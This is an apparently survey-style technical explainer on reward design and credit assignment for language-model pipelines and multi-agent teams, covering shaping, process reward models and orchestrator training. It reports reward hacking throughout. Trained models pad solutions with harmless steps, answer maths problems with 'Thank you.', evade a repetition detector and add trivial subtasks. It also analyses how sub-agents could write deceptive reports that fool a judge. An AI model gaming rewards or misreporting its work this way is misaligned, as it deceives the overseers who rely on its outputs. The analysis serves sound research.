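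SysDPO can train only components whose output probabilities it can calculate or approximate. Unlike Optimas, it can't choose between commercial models or tune the number of retrieved passages. It is also still vulnerable to over-optimisation, which researchers have measured in DPO-style training of single models.

Wang and colleagues first tested it on a language model that writes three captions and an image generator that turns them into pictures. The pictures had to show a steady increase in some quality, such as brightness.

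| Components trained | Sequences in the correct order |
|---|---|
| Neither | 32% |
| Image generator only | 38% |
| Language model only | 65% |
| Both | 73% |

Training each component alone added 6 and 33 percentage points, and training both together added 41. The joint gain is only slightly larger than the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that most of the benefit came from using system-level preferences and little from the components adapting to each other. Keeping the best of four sequences from the untrained system reached 67%. The same image-scoring model ranked the training examples and judged the results, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the system learned to exploit that model's errors.

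The second test compared system-level training with separate training. One small language model drafted an answer and another refined it. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the result with the preferred response in the dataset. The untrained pair won 12.8% of these comparisons. Training each model separately with ordinary DPO raised this to 16.6%, and training them jointly with SysDPO raised it to 19.8%. With only 193 test instructions, the difference between the two methods is about six wins, too few to be confident that joint training is better. The gap was wider against the untrained pair, where SysDPO won 66.4% of comparisons and separate training won 57.3%.

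## Rewards for subtasks and intermediate steps

SysDPO trains on preferences between two whole runs, which don't show which step made one run better. Developers who want a more precise signal can reward intermediate results, such as a finished subtask, a move towards the goal or a sound line of reasoning. Researchers in reinforcement learning have known since the 1990s that such rewards can change what an agent learns to do. They found one form of step reward that provably doesn't, but most step rewards for language models don't have that form.

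### Subtasks that ignore what comes next

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a designer divides a task into subtasks and the agent learns a policy for each. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2008) presents MAXQ, a method in which the designer specifies the actions a subtask may use, the condition that ends it, and a pseudo-reward for each state in which it can end. While working on a subtask, the agent also collects the overall task's ordinary rewards.

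MAXQ computes the value of the whole task by adding up the values of its parts. In Dietterich's main example, a taxi is one move away from a passenger. The subtask "get the passenger" consists of driving there and picking the passenger up, which earns a reward of −2. The rest of the trip is worth 12, a reward of 20 for the delivery minus 8 for driving and unloading, so the total is 10. The policy for getting the passenger is based only on the −2. This does no harm, because the subtask always ends with the passenger in the taxi at the same spot, and the remaining 12 doesn't depend on how the taxi got there.

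The problem arises when a subtask can end in more than one state. Dietterich calls a policy hierarchically optimal if it earns the most total reward of any policy the hierarchy allows, and recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. MAXQ is designed to achieve only recursive optimality.

Dietterich shows the difference with a robot that has to leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room. Each move gives a reward of −1. The rest of the trip gives a total reward of −2 from the upper door and −6 from the lower door. The "exit" subtask has a pseudo-reward of 0 at both doors. Suppose the robot stands four moves from the upper door and three from the lower one.

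| Door | Moves to the door | Rest of the trip | Value for the exit subtask | Value for the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4 | 2 | −4 | −6 |
| Lower | 3 | 6 | −3 | −9 |

The exit subtask sends the robot through the lower door, which makes the whole trip three moves longer. The same kind of mistake happens wherever the lower door is nearer by fewer than four moves. The loss comes entirely from defining the subtask so that both doors count as equally good. The robot hasn't gamed its reward, and the reward contains no measurement error.

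If the designer sets the pseudo-rewards to −2 and −6, the subtask's values become −6 and −9 and the robot picks the right door. But those numbers are the solution to the rest of the task, which the designer usually doesn't know. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts from guesses, solves all the subtasks, corrects the guesses and repeats. The method converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but it isn't always faster than solving the undivided problem. In his own experiments, Dietterich gave acceptable end states a pseudo-reward of 0 and all others a large penalty, such as −100.

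He accepts the weaker standard because it lets the agent solve a subtask without knowing where the solution will be used, and so reuse it elsewhere. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010), which covers hierarchical learning as an application, describes a compromise in which the designer can pass selected facts about the wider task, such as the final destination, to the subtask as inputs. Each added input gives the agent more information for solving the subtask but makes the solution harder to reuse.

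Almost every output of a component built on a language model is a different end state. If the research assistant's retriever finishes as soon as it has ten relevant passages, it will take the ten that are easiest to find, even when one more search would have saved the writer far more work than the search required. To choose well, the retriever needs an objective that includes the value of the passages it hands over.

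The condition that ends a subtask can do even more damage. Dietterich found it easy to write definitions that trap the agent in a loop. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the subtask for the second room ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. A door is closer than the goal from most positions, so the robot walks back into the first room. The exit subtask then sends it out again, and it never reaches the goal even though it completes every subtask.

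### A bonus for moving in the right direction

Designers often add a bonus for progress because a reward that comes only at the end gives an agent little to learn from. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap, it received the bonus while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

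Klassen (2016) gives a numerical example of this problem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the paper in which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell solved it. A bicycle starts at the first of four positions in a row. Each move between positions loses 1 point, and the final move from the fourth position to the goal earns 100 points. The designer then adds 3 points for every move forward.

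| Reward | Direct route | Effect of one extra move forward and back |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 97 | −2 |
| +3 for a move forward | 106 | +1 |
| +3 for a move forward, −3 for a move back | 106 | −2 |

With the bonus in the second row, every detour adds a point, so the agent scores highest by delaying its arrival at the goal as long as it can. Penalising backward moves removes this incentive. The last row differs from the first by 9 points on every route to the goal, so both rewards rank the routes in the same order.

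### Why a potential leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell generalised this repair. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state, and pays the agent for the change in potential at each step:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the step and s′ is the state after it. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward is worth for each step the agent waits for it. In the bicycle example, γ is 1 and the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. The goal also has a potential of 9.

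Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the final state's potential is 0, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. Difference rewards work for the same reason, since they too change a component's reward only by an amount that its own choices can't affect.

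When an agent loops back to a state it has already visited, the extra rewards around the loop sum to exactly 0 if there is no discounting. With discounting, the sum can be positive. For example, if the state has a potential of −10 and γ is 0.9, a two-step loop adds 0.81 × (−10) + 10 = 1.9. But the loop also delays the extra rewards still to come, which reduces their value from 10 to 8.1, so the agent collects a total of 10 whether or not it takes the loop.

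The argument also holds from any state in the middle of a run. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. With the extra rewards, this becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, so the best action stays the best. Klassen adds that the identity holds for every policy, not only optimal ones, so nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal.

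The best potential for each state would be its optimal value, the total reward an agent can expect if it acts optimally from there. The agent could then see immediately from the extra reward how much expected reward each action had lost compared with the best one. Designers don't know these values before training the agent, but a rough estimate can help. For a grid robot whose moves succeed about 80% of the time, Ng and his co-authors used the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

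### Conditions of the guarantee

The potential must depend only on the state, and the designer has to use the same γ as the learner. If γ is 1, every policy must eventually reach a final state where rewards stop. The potential can change during training, but the cancellation holds only if the value added when the agent enters a state is the same value subtracted when it leaves.

The potential must also be 0 at the end of the task. Suppose a retriever has a potential of 0.1 for each passage collected, and an accepted report earns 1. If the run ends with 20 passages and the designer leaves the potential where it is, the retriever keeps 2 points for passages, twice what it earns for an accepted report. Setting the final potential to 0 takes those points back in the last step. (In the bicycle example the goal had a potential of 9, but without discounting the designer can subtract 9 from every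 potential and leave each step's reward the same.)

For a subtask that ends partway through the task, the same rule would preserve the wrong policy. In the two-door room, a potential of 0 at both doors would leave the exit subtask's best policy unchanged, so the robot would still walk to the nearer door. Shaping of this kind speeds up learning of the existing objective, even if that objective is badly defined. To change the policy, the designer can leave the doors' potentials at −2 and −6, which then act as pseudo-rewards.

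With several learning agents, potential-based shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko proved this in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (2011). Lu, Schwartz and Givigi proved it independently in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014), for games in which each player has its own reward and its own potential. They also proved a converse, that for any extra reward that does not come from a potential, there may be a game in which adding it changes the equilibria.

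Preserving the set of equilibria doesn't determine which one the agents reach. In the citation-format example, where the retriever and the writer score 2 if both use format a and 3 if both use b, both arrangements remain equilibria after shaping. Depending on the potential, shaping could steer the two components towards b or towards the lower-scoring a. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko list both faster learning and a better final joint policy as possible benefits of shaping in multi-agent systems.

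Devlin and Kudenko's 2011 paper also carries over an older result that, for agents that keep a table of value estimates, shaping has the same effect as starting the table at the potential's values. A bad potential is then a bad first guess, which experience corrects. But the correction takes time, and a language model trained for only a few hundred updates may not complete it.

### Adding up step scores

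Process reward models apply intermediate rewards to a language model's reasoning. The language model writes a solution in steps, and the process reward model scores each step. Some developers train the process reward model on human judgements of whether each step is correct. Others have a language model complete the solution many times from each step, and label the step with the share of completions that reach the correct answer. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes both kinds of label as expensive.

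Such scorers are useful for choosing among finished solutions. Cheng and colleagues trained one with 7 billion parameters and had it pick the best of 1,024 solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems. Its picks were correct 62.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for a single attempt and 57.4% for the most common answer. Training a model on step scores has worked less well. Cheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek lists process reward models as an unsuccessful attempt in the paper on its R1 reasoning model, and they cite the same paper for the risk that a model learns to exploit rewards generated by a neural network.

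They mainly blame the usual practice in reinforcement learning of adding up rewards. Each step gets credit for its own score plus all the later ones, so a solution can get more total reward by containing more steps that score well. Suppose a scorer gives sound steps 0.9, a serious mistake −0.5 and harmless restatements of the problem 0.8.

| Solution | Sum of scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
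| Four sound steps | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Three sound steps and a mistake | 2.2 | −0.5 |
| The same three sound steps and mistake, with six restatements | 7.0 | −0.5 |

The sum for the padded wrong solution is nearly twice the sum for the correct one. The scorer has made no error in this example, because the restatements really are harmless.

An example from Cheng and colleagues' own training shows the same effect. The model wrote three steps of planning, then six steps of a solution that went wrong. The last column shows the credit under their alternative, which gives low scores much more weight.

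| Step | Score | Credit when scores are added | Credit when low scores dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (first error) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

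Adding the scores taught the model to write planning steps without solving anything. The three planning steps alone would have earned 2.71, more than the 2.54 for the whole attempt.

### Taking the lowest score

Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, makes the value of a solution its lowest step score. Padding then gains nothing, because an extra step can only lower the minimum or leave it where it is. The worst step and all the steps before it receive the minimum as their credit, and the steps after it receive 0. In practice PURE approximates this by multiplying each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), where a small T concentrates nearly all the weight on the lowest score. (The table above uses T = 1 for illustration, and training used 0.1.)

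The researchers trained three small Qwen models on about 8,000 maths problems. When they added up the scores, training of the 7-billion-parameter maths model collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 its average on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. When they used the minimum score instead, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. Training with process rewards reached the same accuracy on MATH500 in about 30% as many steps as training with rewards for correct final answers.

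| Reward | Average on five benchmarks | Average without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5 | 37.5 |
| Process scores only | 49.3 | 45.4 |
| Correct final answers only | 48.3 | 45.3 |
| Process scores, plus final answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 | 46.0 |

Cheng and colleagues highlight the last row as their best model, but its lead comes almost entirely from AMC23, a test of only 40 problems. It scored 82.5% on that test, while the other two trained models both scored 60%. For the two other base models, combining the two rewards still leads by about 2.5 points without AMC23, so the case for combining them doesn't depend on that one result.

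Taking the minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. At step 270 of the run that used only process scores, the share of correct answers fell sharply while the process reward rose, and every run of this kind eventually failed in the same way. The 49.3 figure comes from the best saved checkpoint. A developer has to measure correct answers to identify that checkpoint, and the process scores were supposed to replace that measurement.

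In the late failures, the model answered maths problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The scorer works from left to right and rates each step without information about whether more steps follow, and a polite phrase contains no mathematical error. Taking the minimum step score may even encourage such answers. If each step has a 10% chance of a low score, a ten-step solution has a 65% chance of containing at least one, so very short solutions are the safest.

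Another failure came from the baseline, the average that training subtracts to reduce noise. In one version, the researchers subtracted the average score per step at every step. If that average is 0.2 and two solutions each total 0.5 before subtraction, a two-step solution keeps 0.1, while a ten-step solution falls to −1.5. The model learned to write its whole solution as a single step, which left the scorer with no process to check. Subtracting the baseline per token instead of per step removed this incentive.

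*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, accepts PURE's diagnosis and credits the minimum with suppressing reward hacking. That overstates the minimum's effect, given what happened at step 270. The survey also describes VinePPO, which completes the solution several times from each intermediate point and averages the results instead of using a learned estimate. C3 does much the same for messages between agents. A model can't raise this average with a step that only looks plausible, because only correct final answers count, but each average requires extra runs.

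Process rewards remain rare in teams of language models. Of the 84 works that Zhang selected up to May 2026, 51 have a label for the kind of reward they use. Only two of those are labelled as process rewards, and another 15 combine several kinds. Zhang picked the works by hand, and the counts show that few researchers have tried process rewards in teams, not that they fail there.

### Paying for progress

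Another way to address padding is to reward each step for the change it makes. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step's reward should be the chance of reaching a correct answer after the step minus the chance before it. They present this as related to the potential function. A separate model, the prover, completes the solution many times from each point to estimate these chances, and a verifier learns to predict them.

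Rewarding a step for the change in a prover's chance of success differs greatly from rewarding it for the chance itself. Suppose a strong prover solves a problem 90% of the time, whether it starts from the original question or the model's restatement of it. Five restatements then receive a total reward of 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 if each step's reward is the chance of success, and 0 if it is the change in that chance. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps with a strong prover's chance of success, the trained models only rephrased the question and did not solve it.

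If the prover is the model in training, the progress rewards add nothing, because standard training methods already compute that quantity from the final answers. A very weak prover fails after any step, good or bad, and a very strong one succeeds after any step, so neither one's results distinguish good steps from bad ones. Setlur and colleagues therefore often use the model itself as the prover but give it K attempts and count the best. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For example, if p is 20% after a good step and 5% after a bad one, four attempts raise these probabilities to about 59% and 19%.

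| Attempts (K) | Chance after the good step | Chance after the bad step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In experiments on guiding a search through possible solutions, four attempts worked best. A prover could be weaker than the model it helped. For a 27-billion-parameter model, a 9-billion-parameter prover gave better results than the large model itself.

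Setlur and colleagues tested the method on MATH with Google's Gemma 2 models and compared it with outcome rewards, which score only the complete solution. Guiding the search with progress rewards was more than 8% more accurate than picking the complete solution with the highest outcome score. In reinforcement learning, adding progress rewards to the outcome reward raised accuracy by more than 7%, and the combination matched the accuracy of outcome rewards alone with about a sixth of the training data. Earlier process rewards with automatic labels had gained only 1% to 2%.

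These gains are good evidence that the method speeds up learning where a program can check the final answer. They don't show how well it would work without such a check, because every problem had an outcome reward. The gains don't conflict with the late hacking that Cheng and colleagues saw, because the runs where it occurred had no outcome reward.

The resemblance to a potential is close but incomplete. After the last step the chance of success is either 1 or 0, so over a whole solution the progress rewards add up to the outcome minus the prover's initial chance. If each step received credit for all the later progress rewards as well as its own, the ranking of solutions would stay exactly as the outcome reward has it. But Setlur and colleagues' training rule credits a step only with its own progress. The total credit for a step is

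(the model's own chance of success after the step) + α × (the prover's chance after the step − its chance before)

where α sets the weight of the progress reward.

Suppose the prover's chance of success was 60% before the step and α is 1. After step A the model's own chance is 50% and the prover's is 40%, for a credit of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. After step B the model's chance is 40% and the prover's is 80%, for a credit of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Training favours B, although the model is currently less likely to succeed from B than from A. This may turn out well if the model learns to finish from B as the prover does, and Setlur and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to this kind of exploration. But the shaping theorem no longer guarantees it, so they instead need the prover's ranking of steps not to differ too much from the model's.

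### Where the protection ends

Potential-based shaping protects against a bad potential but not against a bad final reward, because the potentials cancel and leave the final reward to determine what the agent learns. Cheng and colleagues saw a bad final reward ruin a run that combined double-strength process scores with a program that checked final answers. At step 361 the program began to accept long, highly repetitive solutions as correct, and by step 365, after a few updates on such examples, training had collapsed. The researchers tried giving repetitive solutions no reward, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed.

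The theorem also doesn't cover a learned scorer just because its scores depend on the state. With most process reward models, the reward at each step is the score itself, so the rewards don't cancel across steps and the agent keeps whatever it gains from an inflated score. Rewarding changes in the score helps only if the agent that gains from an inflated score also loses that gain when the score is later corrected. This can happen within a single model's solution, as long as each step's credit includes all later rewards and the true outcome replaces the scorer's last estimate.

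In a system with several components, when one component inflates an estimate, the later correction usually reduces another component's reward. Suppose a scorer in the research assistant estimates the chance that graders will accept the report, and each component's reward is the change in that estimate during its turn. The estimate starts at 0.40. The retriever returns passages that repeat the question's wording, and the estimate rises to 0.70, although the true chance is now 0.30. The writer finds nothing usable in the passages, and the estimate drops to 0.30 when its draft appears. The retriever is rewarded with 0.30 even though it made acceptance less likely, and the writer loses 0.40 because of the retriever's mistake.

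If the retriever also received all the later changes and the final outcome, it would gain nothing from the trick. Its total would be the outcome minus 0.40, whatever the scores in between. But that reward is G minus a constant, so it brings back the noise from other components' work that local rewards were meant to remove. Rewarding a component only for its own turn keeps the noise low, much as training on immediate rewards limits how far ahead it plans, but it still has an incentive to do whatever raises its score. The scorer therefore has to be accurate at the point of handover, on outputs that training has selected for high scores. Optimas's local rewards require the same accuracy, and cancellation doesn't provide it.

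## Rewards for orchestrators and sub-agents

In a team of language models, each sub-agent usually returns its work to the orchestrator as a short written report. Training has to assign credit to every agent from a single judgement of the final answer.

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the orchestrator gives the question to two sub-agents. The first finds the city archive's record and correctly reports 1932. The second relies on a travel blog and reports 1936. If the orchestrator chooses 1932, the answer is right, and a shared reward also reinforces the second sub-agent's reliance on blogs. If it chooses 1936, the answer is wrong, and the shared reward penalises the first sub-agent for good research.

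Averaging out such errors takes many attempts, and each attempt takes a lot of compute when it involves dozens of sub-agents. It is also hard to assign credit to the orchestrator's own decisions. As Zhang points out, we can't tell from a successful run with a sub-agent whether the orchestrator would have succeeded without it. Researchers can answer such questions with counterfactual methods such as C3 and SHARP, which rerun or re-score parts of the system. Two other methods from 2026 avoid this extra work. One trains only the orchestrator, and the other uses a judge to filter the credit that sub-agents receive.

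### Training only the orchestrator

Moonshot describes the first method in its technical report *Kimi K2.5* (February 2026). The orchestrator creates a sub-agent by writing instructions for it, then assigns it tasks. The sub-agents are frozen, meaning they run on fixed copies of the model saved earlier in training. Training updates only the orchestrator and treats the sub-agents' reports as outside information, like search results.

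Freezing the sub-agents removes the problem of assigning them credit and keeps their behaviour constant while the orchestrator learns, but it also stops them from getting better at the tasks they receive.

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

Here r_perf scores the final result, r_parallel rewards creating sub-agents and r_finish rewards subtasks that sub-agents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ scale the two bonuses.

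The first bonus addresses serial collapse, in which the orchestrator stops delegating. An orchestrator that is still bad at delegating gets better results by working alone, so training reinforces that. Once it stops delegating entirely, it has no attempts from which to learn that delegation can improve results.

Rewarding the creation of sub-agents can lead to the opposite failure, spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator launches many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully. The second bonus is meant to prevent this. The table shows how the bonuses interact early in training, using invented success rates, weights of 0.2 and a parallel score equal to the number of sub-agents divided by ten.

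| Orchestrator's behaviour | Task reward alone | With parallel bonus | With both bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Five useful subtasks, four finished | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Ten pointless sub-agents, one finished | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Ten trivial subtasks, all finished | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

With only the task reward, the orchestrator does best by working alone. The parallel bonus encourages delegation but favours pointless sub-agents over useful ones, and the finish bonus reverses that preference. Neither bonus prevents the strategy in the last row, where the orchestrator assigns subtasks so easy that they always finish. Zhang interprets the finish bonus as rewarding every sub-agent that reaches the end of its run, in which case trivial subtasks would earn it in full. *Kimi K2.5* describes it more strictly, as a reward for successful completion, so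 its usefulness depends on how well the system can recognise success.

Moonshot therefore reduces both weights to zero over the course of training. Suppose the orchestrator has learned to use its five useful subtasks well and now succeeds 75% of the time. Adding five trivial subtasks would lower this to 72%. With both bonuses in place, the padded version would still earn a higher reward (1.10 compared with 1.01, if nine of the ten subtasks finish). Without the bonuses, the version with only the useful subtasks earns more (0.75 compared with 0.72).

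Unlike potential-based shaping, these bonuses change which behaviour gets the most reward while they last, so their timing matters. If the weights fall too early, the orchestrator may go back to working alone. If they fall too late, it has more time to learn padding, and padding that doesn't affect the answer won't lower the task reward afterwards. Zhang notes that Moonshot has not disclosed its schedule.

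Moonshot also wrote training prompts that required searching many sources at once or following several lines of reasoning. A single agent could hardly finish these tasks within its limits. The prompts did not tell the orchestrator to delegate.

### Counting critical steps

Moonshot limits the orchestrator by critical steps, a measure of how long a run takes when sub-agents work at the same time. A run consists of stages, and in each stage the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or launches a group of sub-agents. The measure adds up the orchestrator's steps and those of the slowest sub-agent in each group:

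critical steps = Σₜ (orchestrator's steps in stage t + maxᵢ steps of sub-agent i in stage t)

Suppose the orchestrator runs one search, launches four sub-agents that take 10, 12, 14 and 40 steps, and then checks one source. The critical steps are 1 + (1 + 40) + 1 = 43, although the agents take 79 steps in total.

| Plan | Total steps | Critical steps | Total ÷ critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79 | 43 | 1.8 |
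| The 40-step subtask split into two of 20 | 79 | 23 | 3.4 |
| Original plus six pointless sub-agents of 5 steps each | 109 | 43 | 2.5 |

A limit on critical steps encourages the second plan, which nearly halves the waiting time. It neither encourages nor discourages the third, because the extra sub-agents finish before the slowest one. The last column is a common measure of speed-up. The third plan raises it from 1.8 to 2.5 without saving any time, so a developer who rewarded this ratio would reward wasted work.

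### Results with and without the swarm

Moonshot calls the orchestrator and its sub-agents a swarm. It compared the swarm with a single Kimi K2.5 agent on BrowseComp, WideSearch and an in-house test. BrowseComp is a set of difficult web research questions, scored by the percentage of correct answers. WideSearch requires collecting many facts from different sources and is scored by F1 on the collected items.

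| Test | Single agent | Single agent that clears its history | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | not reported | 79.0 |
| In-house swarm test | 41.6 | not reported | 58.3 |

*Kimi K2.5* highlights the swarm's 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp, but a single agent gained 14.3 points just by discarding its history whenever its context filled up. The swarm beat that agent by 3.5 points, which is about twice the standard error of the difference between two single runs on BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. The gain on Moonshot's in-house test is larger, but Moonshot designed that test around tasks that suit parallel work.

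On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent. This is strong evidence that the swarm saves time on broad searches, but it doesn't show that the swarm would do better than the single agent with equal total computation. On BrowseComp, for example, the orchestrator could take only 15 steps, but each sub-agent could take 100.

The evaluation also doesn't show how much the reward design contributed, because it compares the finished swarm only with single agents. To find out, Moonshot would have to compare it with swarms whose orchestrators were trained without the bonuses, with the bonuses kept throughout, or alongside their sub-agents. A swarm with an untrained orchestrator would show how much came from the arrangement itself. Moonshot's training curves show parallelism and accuracy rising together, as one would expect if the method worked, but they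 don't show how much each part of the method contributed.

### A label that can only block credit

The second method, LEAD-RL, trains the orchestrator and the sub-agents together, with one model playing both roles under different instructions. In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind Optimas, present it as a way to stop misleading reports from being rewarded when the team succeeds.

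For each question, the system makes four complete attempts, and a judge model marks each final answer right or wrong. Each attempt's team advantage, A, is its reward minus the average reward of the four attempts, divided by the standard deviation of the four rewards. The orchestrator receives A unchanged.

For the sub-agents, the judge model also labels each report helpful, neutral or harmful. It receives the question, the correct answer, the sub-agent's instructions, the report and excerpts from the sub-agent's tool outputs. It does not receive the orchestrator's answer, so it rates the report's value as research rather than the team's success.

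One of the paper's examples shows why a report can be helpful without containing the answer. The question gave several clues to a 1980s cricket match and asked how many extras (runs not credited to a batter) it had. The orchestrator picked five candidate matches and gave each to a sub-agent with the same checklist. Four sub-agents ruled out their matches, and the fifth's report led to the answer, 34. Under the judge's instructions, correctly ruling out a plausible candidate counts as helpful. An unsupported guess is neutral even if it is right, and a report is harmful only if it makes a confident claim that is materially misleading. When the judge's stated confidence is below 0.8, the system treats the label as neutral.

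The label then acts as a gate on the team advantage:

- helpful: max(A, 0)
- neutral: A
- harmful: min(A, 0)

If two out of five attempts succeed, for example, A is about +1.2 for the successes and −0.8 for the failures.

| Label | Credit when the team succeeds (A = +1.2) | Credit when the team fails (A = −0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1.2 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1.2 | −0.8 |
| Harmful | 0 | −0.8 |

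In the bridge example, correct labels would prevent the archive report from being penalised when the orchestrator ignored it, and the blog report from being rewarded when the orchestrator recovered from it. The gate can't turn a failure into a positive signal or a success into a negative one. This also limits what sub-agents can learn, because excellent research in a failed attempt gets no reward. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the labels have no effect.

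LEAD-RL multiplies the gate's output by a weight, which starts at 0.4 and later falls to 0.2, and divides it by the number of sub-agents in the attempt whose credit is not zero. Because of this division, the label on one report can change the rewards for the others. Suppose a failed attempt has four neutral reports. Each receives 0.4 × −0.8 ÷ 4 = −0.08. If the judge labels one of them helpful, it receives 0 and the others receive −0.107 each, so the total penalty is still −0.32. In a successful attempt, a neutral report earns 0.12 if the other three are also neutral, but four times as much, 0.48, if they are all harmful. Dividing by the total number of sub-agents would avoid this.

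### Results from LEAD-RL

Wu and colleagues compared three kinds of reinforcement learning on BrowseComp. All three started from the same model, which had already been trained on examples of delegation. The last two columns show the share of reports that the judge labelled helpful or harmful.

| Training | Correct answers | Critical steps per question | Helpful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.50% | 403 | 27.1% | 12.9% |
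| Orchestrator only, sub-agents fixed | 70.39% | 422 | 27.4% | 11.2% |
| Both, with shared team credit | 71.00% | 323 | 21.2% | 13.8% |
| Both, with gated credit (LEAD-RL) | 73.49% | 244 | 31.5% | 9.9% |

LEAD-RL's accuracy was 2.49 percentage points higher than that of shared team credit, and its critical-path cost was 24.5% lower. The accuracy gain is only about 1.4 times the standard error of a difference between two independent scores, so it may be partly due to chance. The gain over the starting model is 0.99 points, which could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement over the original Ling-3-Flash model, which scored 58.0% with the same tools, came from the earlier training on examples.

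The shorter attempts are more convincing, especially because the reward did not penalise steps. Wu and colleagues suggest that more reliable reports reduce the need for follow-up searches, although they did not measure this directly. The comparison isn't entirely even, since the recorded LEAD-RL training run has 60 updates and the other two have about 35. At update 30, however, LEAD-RL's attempts at the training questions were already 41.5% shorter than those with shared credit, at about the same accuracy.

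The efficiency advantage may not last under longer training. After about 50 updates, LEAD-RL's critical path began to grow faster without a lasting improvement in accuracy. Nothing in the reward discourages this, and none of the 84 works in Zhang's survey trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop.

Helpful reports became rarer under shared credit, which supports the claim that it reinforces the wrong behaviour in sub-agents. But the judge model that labelled reports as helpful or harmful for these figures also supplied the labels during training, so LEAD-RL's better figures could reflect reports that this judge tends to label helpful.

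In the second row, training an orchestrator with fixed sub-agents, as Moonshot does, lowered accuracy and lengthened the critical path. This shows that freezing the sub-agents isn't enough by itself. It doesn't show that Moonshot's training failed, because the experiment used a different model and no bonuses for delegation.

### When a report fools the judge

Averaged over many attempts, the labels act as a reward for the process. Wu and colleagues say they only filter misassigned credit, which is true of a single attempt. Suppose a report has no effect on the answer, and two out of five attempts succeed. If the judge labels the report neutral, its average credit is 0.4 × 1.2 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. If the judge labels it helpful, the negative credit from failed attempts is removed and the average rises to +0.48. Sub-agents therefore have an incentive to write reports that the judge will label helpful,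 even if the reports don't help.

A report that fools the judge isn't penalised when the team fails, but is still rewarded when it succeeds. For example, suppose half of all attempts succeed, so that A is +1 or −1. With honest reports, the team succeeds 60% of the time, and the judge labels 30% of the reports helpful and the rest neutral, regardless of the outcome. With deceptive reports, the team succeeds only 40% of the time, but the judge labels every report helpful.

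| | Honest reports | Deceptive reports |
|---|---|---|
| Team's success rate | 60% | 40% |
| Average credit without the gate | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Average credit with the gate | +0.32 | +0.40 |

Shared team credit, noisy as it is, favours the honest reports. The gate reverses the order, so training would make the team worse.

The restriction still limits the damage. A deceptive report earns credit only when the team succeeds, so in this example deception earns less than honesty once it lowers the success rate below 32%. A report that always ruined the answer would earn nothing, even if the judge labelled it helpful. With an unrestricted bonus that added 2 points to the team advantage for each helpful label, the same report would average +1.0, compared with +0.8 for an honest one.

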